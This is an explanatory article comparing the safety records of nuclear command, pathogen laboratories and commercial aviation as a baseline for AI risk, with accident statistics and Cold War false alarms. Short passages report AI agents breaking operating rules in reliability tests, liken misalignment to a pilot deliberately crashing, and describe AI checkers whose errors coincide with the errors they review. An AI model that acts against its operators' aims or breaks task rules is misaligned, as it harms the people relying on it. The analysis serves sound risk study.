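# The safety record of nuclear command, pathogen research and aviation as a baseline for AI risk

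## What the comparison claims and the terms it uses

In nuclear command, pathogen research and commercial aviation, a trained person's mistake can kill a great many people. Experts in all three fields have made mistakes for decades, but the worst possible outcome in each has happened rarely or never. As AI systems begin to do work that human experts did, some writers use this history as a baseline, comparing AI with the failure rate and range of outcomes under human experts. Others think it is a poor guide to what AI might do.

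### The three systems

In commercial aviation, airlines employ the crews that carry passengers and freight, manufacturers build the aircraft, and public bodies such as the US Federal Aviation Administration write and enforce the rules. According to *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, there were around 40 million commercial flights a year before the pandemic, with only a handful of fatal crashes. A catastrophe in this field is the loss of one or two full airliners. The collision at Tenerife in 1977 killed 583 people, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025). The hijackings of 11 September 2001 killed around 3,000, but they were deliberate. The death toll of an accident is limited by the number of people on board and under the flight path.

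Universities, public-health agencies, companies and armed forces run laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. These laboratories study the pathogens to develop vaccines, tests and treatments, and some states have also used such laboratories to make weapons. The main fear is a pandemic started by a pathogen escape, which is an accidental release from a laboratory. An anthrax leak in the Soviet Union in 1979 killed 68 people within six weeks, even though anthrax rarely spreads between people. For a pathogen that does spread between people, Ortega cites Klotz and Sylvester's estimate of tens of millions of deaths from one escape.

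Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people and systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders. In each of the nine nuclear-armed states, the armed forces run it under political leaders. It must deliver a genuine order within minutes and never deliver a mistaken one. The catastrophe in this field is a nuclear war started in error, which has not happened. A chapter from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory ranks the consequences of using even one nuclear weapon above those of every other disaster it considers, except a large conventional war.

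Nuclear power is a separate subject from nuclear command, though writing about AI often conflates the two. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, describes researchers who look to the regulation of reactors and civil aviation for lessons in managing risk. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses reactors rather than weapons as its comparison because critics had objected that AI lacks the central control, clear physical constraints and discrete catastrophes of nuclear weapons.

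### The argument from the record and the opposite reading

The argument has three premises:

1. For decades, fallible people have run nuclear arsenals, pathogen laboratories and air travel.
2. Over those decades the worst outcomes have been rare or absent.
3. An AI system that errs no more often than those people would inherit their record.

If all three hold, handing the work to such a system would leave the worst outcomes about as rare as they are now.

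Much of the argument's appeal comes from the widely accepted point that experts are fallible. Chatham House (2023), the London think tank, wrote in a paper on nuclear decision-making that people are easily swayed by short-term gains, tend to take the easiest option and follow social norms. If people with those habits have kept nuclear weapons for decades without a nuclear war, the argument goes, then safety cannot have required anyone to be perfect, and AI need not be perfect either.

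The comparison depends mostly on the idea that a safety record set by people can carry over to AI. That is plausible where the AI enters the same job, with the same procedures and supervision, and has first proved itself on lesser tasks, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts. It is less plausible where the procedures and supervision change too. *Don't Worry*, an essay on arguments that AI disasters cannot happen, warns against applying solid evidence outside the conditions that produced it, unless those conditions cannot change or the result extrapolates smoothly. Its example is the evidence against a nuclear chain reaction, which held only until physicists had moderators (materials that slow neutrons) and plutonium.

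The opposite reading of the same accident counts is that people erred often, and that luck and other people kept the errors from becoming disasters. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report on cases of near nuclear use, found that individual decisions, "often in disobedience of protocol and political guidance", had on several occasions "saved the day". Science 2.0's *There Have Been 13 Nuclear Weapon Near-Misses Since 1962* reprints the report's judgement that the world "has, indeed, been lucky". Chatham House recounts the best-known case, in which Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a satellite warning of an American launch in 1983 to be a false alarm because of what he called a "funny feeling in his gut".

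Ordinary checks matter as well as heroic ones. Commenting on alyssavance's essay, dsj observed that humans make errors all the time and that institutions add safeguards so that no outcome depends on one person. Another commenter, dadadarren, suggested that everyday jobs have evolved around the mistakes people tend to make, so putting an AI into an unchanged job would obviously cause problems. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly argues that mistakes still happen in safety-critical fields, which stay safe because they preserve ways to report, contest and recover from error. If so, an AI that replaces both the person at the console and the colleague who would have questioned the order removes part of what produced the safety record, even if the AI rarely errs.

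The two readings differ on whether the accident count is a fair sign of how often experts err or mostly shows how rarely everyone else misses an error.

### Counting failures

A system's safety record is the number of failures of a stated severity, compared with how much the system was used, which is its *exposure*. The *rate* is the number of failures divided by the exposure. For example, if airlines have four fatal crashes in 40 million flights, the exposure is 40 million flights and the rate is one fatal crash per ten million flights.

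To say that an AI "errs no more often" than a person, one has to count both their errors in the same unit, and the choice of unit matters. In an essay, alyssavance supposed that each flight gives the pilot 100 chances to crash the plane, and estimated roughly one fatal mistake per billion chances. For American drivers, one death per 100 million miles and 100 decisions a mile gives one in ten billion. The essay acknowledges that these are rough estimates, and commenters disputed the unit. ArthurB replied that drivers make far more than 100 decisions a mile and can correct most of the wrong ones with another decision. Ivan Vendrov thought it unfair to compare such figures with the accuracy of an image classifier, since a driver who sees something puzzling ahead can slow down. An AI that gets 99.9% of test questions right sounds dependable, but the same success rate across 40 million flights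 a year would mean 40,000 failed to land safely.

When no failures have occurred, it is hard to estimate how often to expect one. *Your Book Review*, on the book *Safe Enough?*, describes this problem in the early nuclear power industry, where plants had not failed and nobody could say whether to expect a failure once a decade, once a century or once a millennium. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. In these terms, someone can observe a frequency of zero to date and still assign a probability above zero.

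*Severity* is the amount of harm a failure does. A pathogen escape that infects one cleaner and another that starts an epidemic each count as one failure and differ only in severity. Which events belong in the count is also open to dispute. The writer Gwern asked, in reply to alyssavance, whether a pilot who deliberately flies into a mountain is an instance of human unreliability, since the passengers die either way. alyssavance answered that intentional murder resembles misalignment (an AI acting against the aims of the people who built or use it) more than it resembles error. If so, a record of honest mistakes provides little evidence about how an AI with bad aims would behave.

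In a *near miss*, some safeguards fail, but the remaining ones, or chance, prevent the harm. For example, a controller clears two aircraft onto one runway, and the second crew sees the first aircraft in time and climbs away. Such an event can support both readings, because the crew's lookout was a safeguard that worked but might have failed in fog. Near misses also go unrecorded, and in the nuclear case this is deliberate. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory chapter, states have very strong incentives to hide their close calls. Aghlani, who co-wrote the report *Too Close for Comfort*, thinks it likely, in an article of the same name, that secrecy still conceals others.

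A *common-cause failure* is one fault that disables several supposedly independent parts or safeguards together, as when a basement flood stops both the main pump and its backup. A *fault tree* is a diagram engineers use to calculate the probability of an accident from the probabilities of the failures that must combine to cause it. Suppose an accident requires an operator to make an error, which happens once in 100 tasks, and a reviewer to miss it, which happens once in 100 errors. If the two failures are independent, engineers multiply their probabilities and get one accident in 10,000 tasks.

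Suppose an AI replaces the operator and errs half as often, once in 200 tasks. If a second copy of the same AI replaces the reviewer and misses every error the first copy makes, the accident rate becomes one in 200. That is fifty times higher than before, even though the operator has improved, because multiplying the two error rates is valid only when the failures are independent.

In real systems, errors fall somewhere between independence and perfect overlap. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared committees of human raters with AI models on questions about AI safety. The humans got 62.5% right and the model 65.3%, but they tended to fail on different questions. On a scale from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones, human and model scored 0.41, while two different models, Sonnet and Gemini, scored 0.60. People are therefore a better check on a model's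 work than a second model is, though still far from an independent one. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) applies the same logic to AI that checks human work. It argues that such an AI adds safety even when its accuracy is mediocre, because its errors are largely unrelated to human lapses of attention. It also argues that the greatest danger arises when people defer uncritically to wrong AI outputs.

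A fault tree covers only the failures that the people who built it thought of. Kaplan and Garrick discuss a critic of a reactor safety study who worried about whatever was missing from its list, and they concede that the critic has a point. They propose adding a category called "other" and assigning it a probability based on the available evidence.

### Average error and worst outcome

For Kaplan and Garrick, an analysis of risk answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each possible course of events is a scenario *s* with a probability *p* and a damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

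R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities from the worst end produces a curve that shows the chance of reaching at least each level of damage. Kaplan and Garrick write that a single number is "not a big enough concept" for risk. They call the common definition, probability times consequence, misleading because it equates an unlikely disaster with a frequent nuisance.

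A hypothetical example shows what the single number leaves out. In it, human experts and an AI system each make a million decisions, and each error causes some number of units of harm.

| | Human experts | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that do 1 unit of harm | 9,990 | 4,999 |
| Errors that do 100 units | 10 | 0 |
| Errors that do 5,000 units | 0 | 1 |
| Error rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| Total harm | 10,990 | 9,999 |
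| Worst single error | 100 | 5,000 |

The AI makes half as many errors as the humans and does less harm in total, but its worst error is fifty times as bad as their worst. Half of the AI's total harm comes from that one error. Statisticians call this a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total. Testing would probably miss the worst error, which occurs once in a million decisions. In a trial of 10,000 decisions, the AI would make about 50 errors and the humans about 100, but the worst error would have only about a 1% chance of appearing.

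Small errors can also add up to a large disaster if they happen at the same time. Suppose 1,000 monitoring stations each have a human operator who fails on one day in 100, independently of the others. About ten stations fail on a typical day, and hardly ever more than 25. Now suppose copies of one AI model replace the operators, and all the copies fail together on one day in 1,000. The average error rate falls to a tenth of what it was. But if the network can cope with up to 50 failed stations at a time, it goes from practically never failing to failing completely about once every three years.

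So far, tests of whether real AI systems fail like this have come from mild settings. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) says that failures of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions, commonly have heavy-tailed severity, meaning that most are benign and some are catastrophic. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They left safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. The newest models broke the rules markedly less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity.

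Rabanser and colleagues calculate the safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity. They credit this formula to Kaplan and Garrick, who had warned against it. The severity weights run from 0.25 for a low violation to 1.0 for a high one, so the worst violation an agent could commit counts only four times as much as a minor one. The detailed safety results come from 26 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, where the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

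## Commercial aviation: the record and how it was achieved

Commercial aviation has the most complete safety record of the three fields. Airliner crashes are frequent and public enough that several organisations calculate the accident rate per flight every year.

### One year, counted three ways

IATA, a trade association whose members carry about 85% of the world's air traffic, counted 51 accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal, and 394 people died on board. Two crashes accounted for more than three-quarters of those deaths. On 29 January, PSA Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet, collided with a US Army helicopter while approaching Washington to land, killing all 64 people on the jet and three in the helicopter. On 12 June, Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787, lost power and crashed after taking off from Ahmedabad. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, 241 of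 the 242 people on board and 19 people on the ground died, and investigators had not finished their work in July 2026.

ICAO, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, counted 85 accidents in the same year, four of them fatal, and 387 deaths. Its accident total is higher because it includes events that cause serious injuries, such as a passenger breaking a leg in turbulence. Turbulence accounted for 24 of the 66 accidents of 2023 in ICAO's *Safety Report* (2024). IATA counts an event only if someone dies or the aircraft suffers major structural damage above a threshold of at most $1 million.

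ICAO counts fewer fatal accidents than IATA because it covers only scheduled flights, while IATA also includes charters. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) marks two of the year's fatal crashes as charter cargo (a UPS freighter in Louisville and an ACT Airlines freighter in Hong Kong). Those two probably explain half of the gap. The death tolls are almost the same but cover different people. ICAO includes people on the ground, so its toll for Air India 171 is 260. The 394 deaths IATA counts were all on board, and its *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) lists 35 other deaths separately.

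Boeing counted 36 accidents, three of them fatal. Its count excludes propeller aircraft, Soviet-built and Chinese-built aircraft, and any crash whose cause ICAO's reviewers still class as undetermined. Air India 171 is in that last group, so Boeing's table of losses by aircraft type, published ten months after the crash, shows zero for the 787. The same rule excluded EgyptAir flight 804, which crashed in 2016. Boeing added it only recently, after the reviewers reclassified the crash as a fire.

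There were three, four or eight fatal accidents in 2025, depending on which of these counts one uses. None of the counts is wrong, so anyone who compares an AI system with "the aviation accident rate" has to choose one.

### The decline since 1959

Boeing's accident statistics begin in 1959, near the start of jet travel. Since then, large Western-built jets have made 998 million departures and had 645 fatal accidents, which killed 30,434 people on board. The last ten years account for 31 of those accidents and 1,115 of those deaths. The fatal accident rate dropped steeply in the first decade of jets and has kept falling since, though it varies from year to year. It was 60% lower in 2016–2025 than in the ten years before.

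Boeing's regional figures imply about 285 million departures in the last decade, or roughly one fatal accident per nine million departures. From 1959 to 2015, the average was one per 1.2 million or so. Including Air India 171 would raise the last decade's count of fatal accidents only from 31 to 32, but it would increase deaths on board by more than a fifth.

IATA's figures are worse, partly because they include turboprops (propeller aircraft with turbine engines), which have almost four times as many accidents per flight as jets. They have also improved, from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. IATA's $1 million damage threshold has not changed since 2005, so inflation has brought milder accidents into the count and hidden some of the improvement.

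IATA measures the risk to a single traveller by counting an accident that kills everyone on board as 1, one that kills half of them as 0.5, and so on. The average for 2021–2025 was 0.12 per million flights. At that rate, someone who took one flight every day would fly for about 23,000 years, on average, before dying in a crash.

All these rates are per flight, not per hour or mile. Boeing explains that accidents track departures more closely. Landing takes up about 1% of the time in a typical flight and accounts for 35% of fatal accidents, whereas cruising takes up 57% and accounts for 10%. A long flight is therefore not much more dangerous than a short one, and a rate per mile would make long-haul airlines look safer than short-haul airlines even if their crews took off and landed equally safely.

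### How much of one year is chance

IATA counted seven fatal accidents in 2024 and eight in 2025. Whether that is a deterioration depends on how much the number would move if nothing about safety had changed. For rare events that happen independently of one another, the Poisson distribution gives the answer. If λ is the expected number of events, the probability of exactly *k* is

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

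At one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, 38.7 million flights should produce about 6.9 fatal accidents (38.7 / 5.6). In a Poisson distribution with that mean, the probability of seven or fewer accidents is 0.61, which leaves 0.39 for eight or more. An industry whose safety never changed would therefore have about four years in ten at least as bad as 2025. In 97 years out of 100, its count would be between 2 and 12. Crashes are not perfectly independent, because one design fault can cause two of them, so real counts should vary slightly more.

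The low count in 2023, when there was only one fatal accident, is harder to attribute to chance. At the same rate, a year with one or none would occur about once in 85 years. But the number of fatal accidents was ordinary in each of the next two years.

Longer periods are more informative. At the 2012–2016 rate, the flights of 2021–2025 would have had about 49 fatal accidents, but there were about 31. If the old rate still held, a shortfall that large would occur by chance well under 1% of the time, so the improvement is very probably real.

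Deaths vary far more than accidents, as ICAO's figures for scheduled flights show. Those for 2024 come from ICAO (2025).

| Year | Accidents | Fatal accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 114 | 6 | 239 |
| 2020 | 48 | 4 | 298 |
| 2021 | 48 | 4 | 104 |
| 2022 | 64 | 7 | 160 |
| 2023 | 66 | 1 | 72 |
| 2024 | 95 | 10 | 296 |
| 2025 | 85 | 4 | 387 |

Even with tens of millions of flights a year, the annual death toll depends mostly on whether one or two large aircraft crash. Deaths rose in 2020 even though the pandemic cut the number of flights by 42%. In 2025 fatal accidents fell from ten to four, but deaths also rose that year because one aircraft accounted for two-thirds of them. ICAO's *Safety Report* (2018) had called 2017, with 50 deaths, the safest year on record. A single crash of a well-filled airliner is enough to turn a year like that into one like 2025.

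### How airlines and regulators learn from failures

Part of the long decline comes from better engines, better instruments and design rules that require catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which conventionally means less than once in a billion flight hours. Another part comes from a routine in which reports lead to investigations, then recommendations, then rules. A 1974 crash in Virginia shows how this routine works and what happened when one step was missing.

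On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA flight 514 descended too early while approaching Washington Dulles, and the aircraft hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had a system for reporting such incidents and warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for warning TWA's pilots.

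**Reporting.** In 1976 NASA began running a national reporting system for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, controllers and mechanics report their own mistakes and any hazards they have noticed. NASA removes the names before it passes anything on, and it has no power to discipline a pilot. The FAA can discipline pilots, but it waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A pilot who expects to lose their licence for admitting that they flew at the wrong altitude will keep quiet, and the regulator may then learn only after a crash that a chart was confusing. The system cannot show how often mistakes happen, because nobody knows how many go unreported. Accidents and serious incidents can be counted more reliably, because ICAO's member states have a duty to report them.

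**Investigation.** Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that founded ICAO, the state where an accident happens must investigate it. The states of the airline and the manufacturer may take part. The purpose is to prevent another accident, and the annex expressly rules out apportioning blame. Investigators rely heavily on the flight recorders, which took two years to recover from the Atlantic after Air France 447 crashed. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. It is independent of the FAA and can therefore criticise it. After TWA 514 crashed, the board faulted both the crew's early descent and air traffic procedures so unclear that pilots and controllers misunderstood each other's responsibilities.

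The board can recommend changes but cannot order them. It addresses each recommendation to whoever can act on it, often the FAA. The US Department of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days and may reject a recommendation, but must do so publicly.

**Mandatory change.** The regulator then decides whether to make a rule. After the Virginia crash, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that sounds an alarm when the ground is too close. Flying a working aircraft into the ground was once a common kind of accident. In 2025 ICAO recorded one on a scheduled flight. When a particular type of aircraft has a problem, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, which orders an inspection or repair and normally sets a deadline. Operators may usually keep flying the aircraft until then, though some emergency directives require the work before the next flight. Regulators abroad usually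 do the same. ICAO maintains more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices for its 193 member states.

The routine can also fail when the information is already available. Weeks after the collision of PSA 5342, the National Transportation Safety Board reported that airliners and helicopters around the same airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other more than 15,000 times in little more than three years. These near misses were in the data before the collision, but nobody had moved the helicopter route.

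In many countries, accident investigations never lead to a published final report. IATA found that states had completed investigations with a final report, as the Chicago Convention requires, for only 127 of the 203 accidents in 2019–2023 (63%). Delay explains some of the gap, since an investigation often takes more than a year, but nearly a quarter of the accidents in 2018 still have no final report either. IATA classifies a growing number of accidents as "other end state" because it lacks the information to say what happened, and other airlines can learn very little from them.

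### What limits the loss in one accident

The deadliest accident in aviation history happened on a runway at Tenerife on 27 March 1977. In fog, the captain of a KLM Boeing 747 began his take-off without clearance while a Pan Am 747 was still taxiing along the same runway. The collision killed 583 of the 644 people on the two aircraft. Controllers and pilots have since used the word "take-off" only for the clearance itself, and airlines began to train junior crew to challenge a captain.

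No accident in the almost fifty years since Tenerife has killed as many people. The number of seats limits how many people can die on board an aircraft, and that limit is a little higher than the Tenerife toll suggests. The largest airliner, the Airbus A380, may carry up to 853 passengers, though airlines fit far fewer seats. A crash can also kill people on the ground, as it did in Ahmedabad, but it does not make aircraft elsewhere more likely to crash.

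A design fault can cause common-cause failures because every aircraft of the type has it, so in principle it could bring down hundreds of aircraft. In practice, the fault appears on one flight at a time, and regulators can ground the rest, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX after its second crash. This safeguard works only if the failures are far enough apart for people to notice what they have in common before more aircraft fail.

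The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about five times as many people as the collision at Tenerife, and roughly nine in ten of the victims were not on the aircraft. Boeing's accident statistics exclude the attacks, along with all other sabotage, hijacking, terrorism and military action. This makes sense because an accident rate estimates how often crews, machines and weather cause accidents when everybody involved wants the aircraft to land safely. Hijackers choose their moment and their target, and can take four aircraft in one morning, so the number of safe flights beforehand is a poor guide to the risk of an attack. ICAO's totals appear to have included such deaths, since its *Safety Report* (2017) attributes a two-year rise in deaths to acts of unlawful interference.

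The remedies also differ and can work against each other. After 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that nobody could force from outside. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out his captain and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Someone at the controls who means to do harm can also exceed the ceiling of several hundred deaths that applies to mistakes.

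### Why the region matters

According to IATA, airlines registered in Africa had 9.37 accidents per million flights from 2021 to 2025, while those in North Asia, which includes China, had 0.18. The rate was 1.33 for North America and 1.11 for Europe. These airlines fly many of the same types of aircraft under the same international standards, so the fifty-fold spread is hard to attribute to the aircraft or to general human fallibility. Because accident rates vary this much, "as safe as a human crew" can mean very different levels of safety.

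Some of the spread has little to do with institutions. African airlines fly more turboprops, for example, but their jets alone had 5.37 accidents per million flights, against 0.98 for jets worldwide. That is roughly 15 accidents in five years, where the world rate would have produced about three, and the difference is too large to be chance. Runways, weather and navigation aids also differ, although public authorities provide the runways and navigation aids. IATA says rigid obstacles near runways probably made several survivable accidents fatal.

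Airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit also had fewer accidents over the five years, with 0.92 per million flights compared with 2.40 for airlines not on it. This comparison overstates the audit's effect, since well-run airlines are more likely to seek an audit and the unaudited airlines mostly fly turboprops. Measuring how much the audit itself contributes would require comparing similar airlines before and after they joined the register.

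The share of investigations completed matches accident rates less closely. Africa had the highest accident rate, and its states completed only 19% of their investigations, the lowest share of any region. But the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, completed the highest share, 81%, and its airlines had 2.26 accidents per million flights, more than any region except Africa. North Asia had the lowest accident rate but completed only 67%. One likely reason is that airlines also learn from other countries' investigations. An airline in Shanghai benefits from a directive that followed a crash in Ohio, whether or not its own government publishes reports on time. It does need a national authority that enforces the directive. In ICAO's audits of these authorities, the world average score is 69%, and the greatest weaknesses are in resolving known safety problems,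 keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out inspections.

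## Nuclear command: false alarms, weapon accidents and no accidental war

No international body counts nuclear accidents as ICAO counts air crashes. Each nuclear-armed state decides what to disclose. Most of what historians know comes from American files released decades later, often with passages blacked out.

A nuclear war could start in error in three ways. In an *accidental detonation*, a crash, fire or electrical fault sets off a weapon. In an *unauthorised launch*, someone with access to a weapon fires it without a valid order. In a *launch on false information*, a leader gives a genuine order because the warning system has falsely reported an attack. An accidental detonation could kill many people without starting a war, but somebody might mistake it for an attack. Engineers at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worried about this in 1959, according to *New Details on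 the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), by the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that obtains secret documents under freedom-of-information law.

As far as anyone outside the governments concerned knows, none of the three has happened. The nearest thing to an exception is a Newsweek report that President Kennedy heard, soon after taking office, of two accidental launches of nuclear-tipped anti-aircraft missiles. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), by the Center for Defense Information, another Washington research group, repeats the report, but the Pentagon's list of accidents includes neither launch.

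### What remains secret

The United States has disclosed the most, but slowly. The National Security Archive took 12 years to obtain one report on the 1983 Soviet war scare, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). When someone asked the US National Security Agency in 2008 for its files on the scare, the agency refused to release them and sent a printout of a Wikipedia article, History News Network reports. The public learned of one May 1980 false alarm only in 2012.

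Russia has released far less. China, Pakistan and North Korea have published no list of accidents or false alarms, and Israel does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Accidents*, by the William J. Perry Project, an educational group, states that many more accidents have happened outside the United States, but gives no number.

A nuclear explosion is very hard to hide from the seismometers and other instruments that detect nuclear tests. The record of no accidental detonations is therefore fairly reliable even for secretive states, but these instruments do not detect near misses.

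### From sensor to launch order

During the Cold War, the United States used radars to detect an attack, along with satellites that could detect the heat of a missile's exhaust. Their data went to a bunker in Colorado run by NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watched for attacks. NORAD's displays also appeared at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and at the Pentagon's command centre. If a warning looked serious, officers at these headquarters held a Threat Assessment Conference by telephone. The next level, a Missile Attack Conference, brought in the president and the defence secretary. If the president ordered a launch, the crews checked the codes in the order before carrying it out.

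The whole sequence had to finish before a missile arrived. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), also by the National Security Archive, reports that the radars of the early 1960s provided about 15 minutes of warning, and the satellites that followed provided 25 to 30. One radar network of the 1960s gave only three to seven minutes of warning for missiles from submarines near the American coast. Presidential advisers estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide.

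These margins look small compared with the time officers needed to dismiss a false alarm in 1979, which was six minutes by one account and eight by another. That left time for a decision when the warning was half an hour, but missiles arriving with seven minutes' warning could have landed while the officers were still conferring.

### Five false alarms

On 5 October 1960, a new early-warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon rising over Norway, which triggered a report of a missile attack. The designers had not allowed for an echo from so far away. Officers soon recognised the report as false, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. Any retaliation would still have required the president's decision. It would also have been slow, because most of the weapons in 1960 would have gone by bomber, and commanders can recall a bomber in flight.

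The alarm of 9 November 1979 began inside NORAD, where staff were testing software that simulated a Soviet attack. The simulated attack somehow passed into the live warning system. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests, but there was no money for one. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described what followed in a report to President Carter attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House memo. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed anomalies, because they also received data directly from the sensors. The display showed over 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites no launches. A Threat Assessment Conference dismissed the alarm in under six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes. The alarm stopped one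 level below the president, and a launch would still have required his decision and passed through the crews' own checks. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had already taken off, but the president was not on board.

Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did in those minutes. Brown told Carter that none of them had gone on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their aircraft. Brown had the better information, but he was defending his own department.

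Brown wrote that "the system corrects errors" before they spread dangerously, and that NORAD had made a repeat impossible. Three more false alarms followed within seven months. NORAD's computers routinely sent messages giving the number of missiles launched as 000. On 3 June 1980 a 46-cent chip apparently failed and some zeros became 2s, so the messages reported first 2 and then 200 missiles from submarines. Bomber crews started their engines. The sensors again showed nothing, and commanders called off the response, so the president's decision and the crews' checks again went unused. In the Pacific, an airborne command post took off after officers had already judged the warning false.

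The same fault recurred on 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers to find the cause. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (The White House, 1980) reports that this time officers contained it without a conference. The following month Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD could not get the suspect chip to fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

In a well-known story about one of these alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles, then a second reporting 2,200. He was a minute from telephoning the president when his assistant called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive places the calls in November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980. The June date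 fits the White House memo better, because the memo puts that day's conference in the early morning.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the exhaust of American missiles and reported five launches. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm. He acted partly on a "funny feeling", but also because a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, the system was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Petrov could not launch anything himself. If he had passed the warning on as genuine, at least three safeguards would have remained: the military commanders above him, the Soviet leader, and the ground radars, which would have found no missiles a few minutes later. Nobody can say whether the leadership would have waited for the radars.

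The alarm of 25 January 1995 reached a higher level of command than any of the others. Russian radar crews saw a rocket rising from Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine. It was a research rocket, built to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The only remaining safeguards against a mistaken launch were his decision and the crews who would have carried it out. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

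In 1979 and 1980, officers caught the error because the sensors were independent of the computers that had failed. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that this protection would have been weaker if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, and that officers might have been jumpier during a period of serious tension with Moscow.

On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm sound as the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots had heard that there would be no drills, so they believed that war was starting. The base commander telephoned Minnesota and learned of the error, and an officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop the aircraft.

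A false alarm in one country can also cause a real alarm in another. After the alarm of 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and put their own forces on alert too. An official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

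### How close 1983 and 1995 came to war

Historians disagree most about Able Archer, a NATO exercise of November 1983 in which commanders practised a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Some think Soviet leaders feared the exercise was cover for a real attack and prepared to strike first. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". Part of the evidence came from Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Europe at the time. *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, from Nukewatch, quotes his account that Soviet aircraft had stopped flying for a week when photographs showed fully armed fighters on alert in East Germany.

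The sceptics can cite a 1984 CIA estimate that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. The historian Simon Miles has since argued, from archives of the former Soviet bloc, that the scare over Able Archer is largely a myth. The armed fighters are compatible with either view, because a cautious air force might prepare its defences during a large enemy exercise whether or not its leaders expected war. Records of what those leaders said to each other would be better evidence, but most remain closed.

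People disagree about how much danger the opening of the nuclear briefcase in 1995 indicates. Those who regard the incident as very dangerous stress that a warning reached a president who had only minutes to decide. Others reply that a single rocket, during a period of good relations, gave little reason to retaliate, and that officers opened the briefcase because the procedure called for it. Both sides can be right. The earlier steps failed to stop the false alarm, but the president may still have been very unlikely to order a strike.

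### The count of weapon accidents

The official American list has 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980. Maggelet and Oskins (2014), in *How Many Broken Arrows?*, trace its growth from 17 accidents in 1968 to 27 in 1977 and 32 in 1980, and note that it still omits four failed launches of Thor missiles at Johnston Island, in the Pacific, in 1962. The Pentagon counts fires, losses, contamination and explosions, but it classed a warhead's fall aboard a ship in 1966 as a lesser "incident" because the warhead was only dented. A study from the 1970s, cited by the William J. Perry Project, used a wider definition and found that at least 1,200 American weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968.

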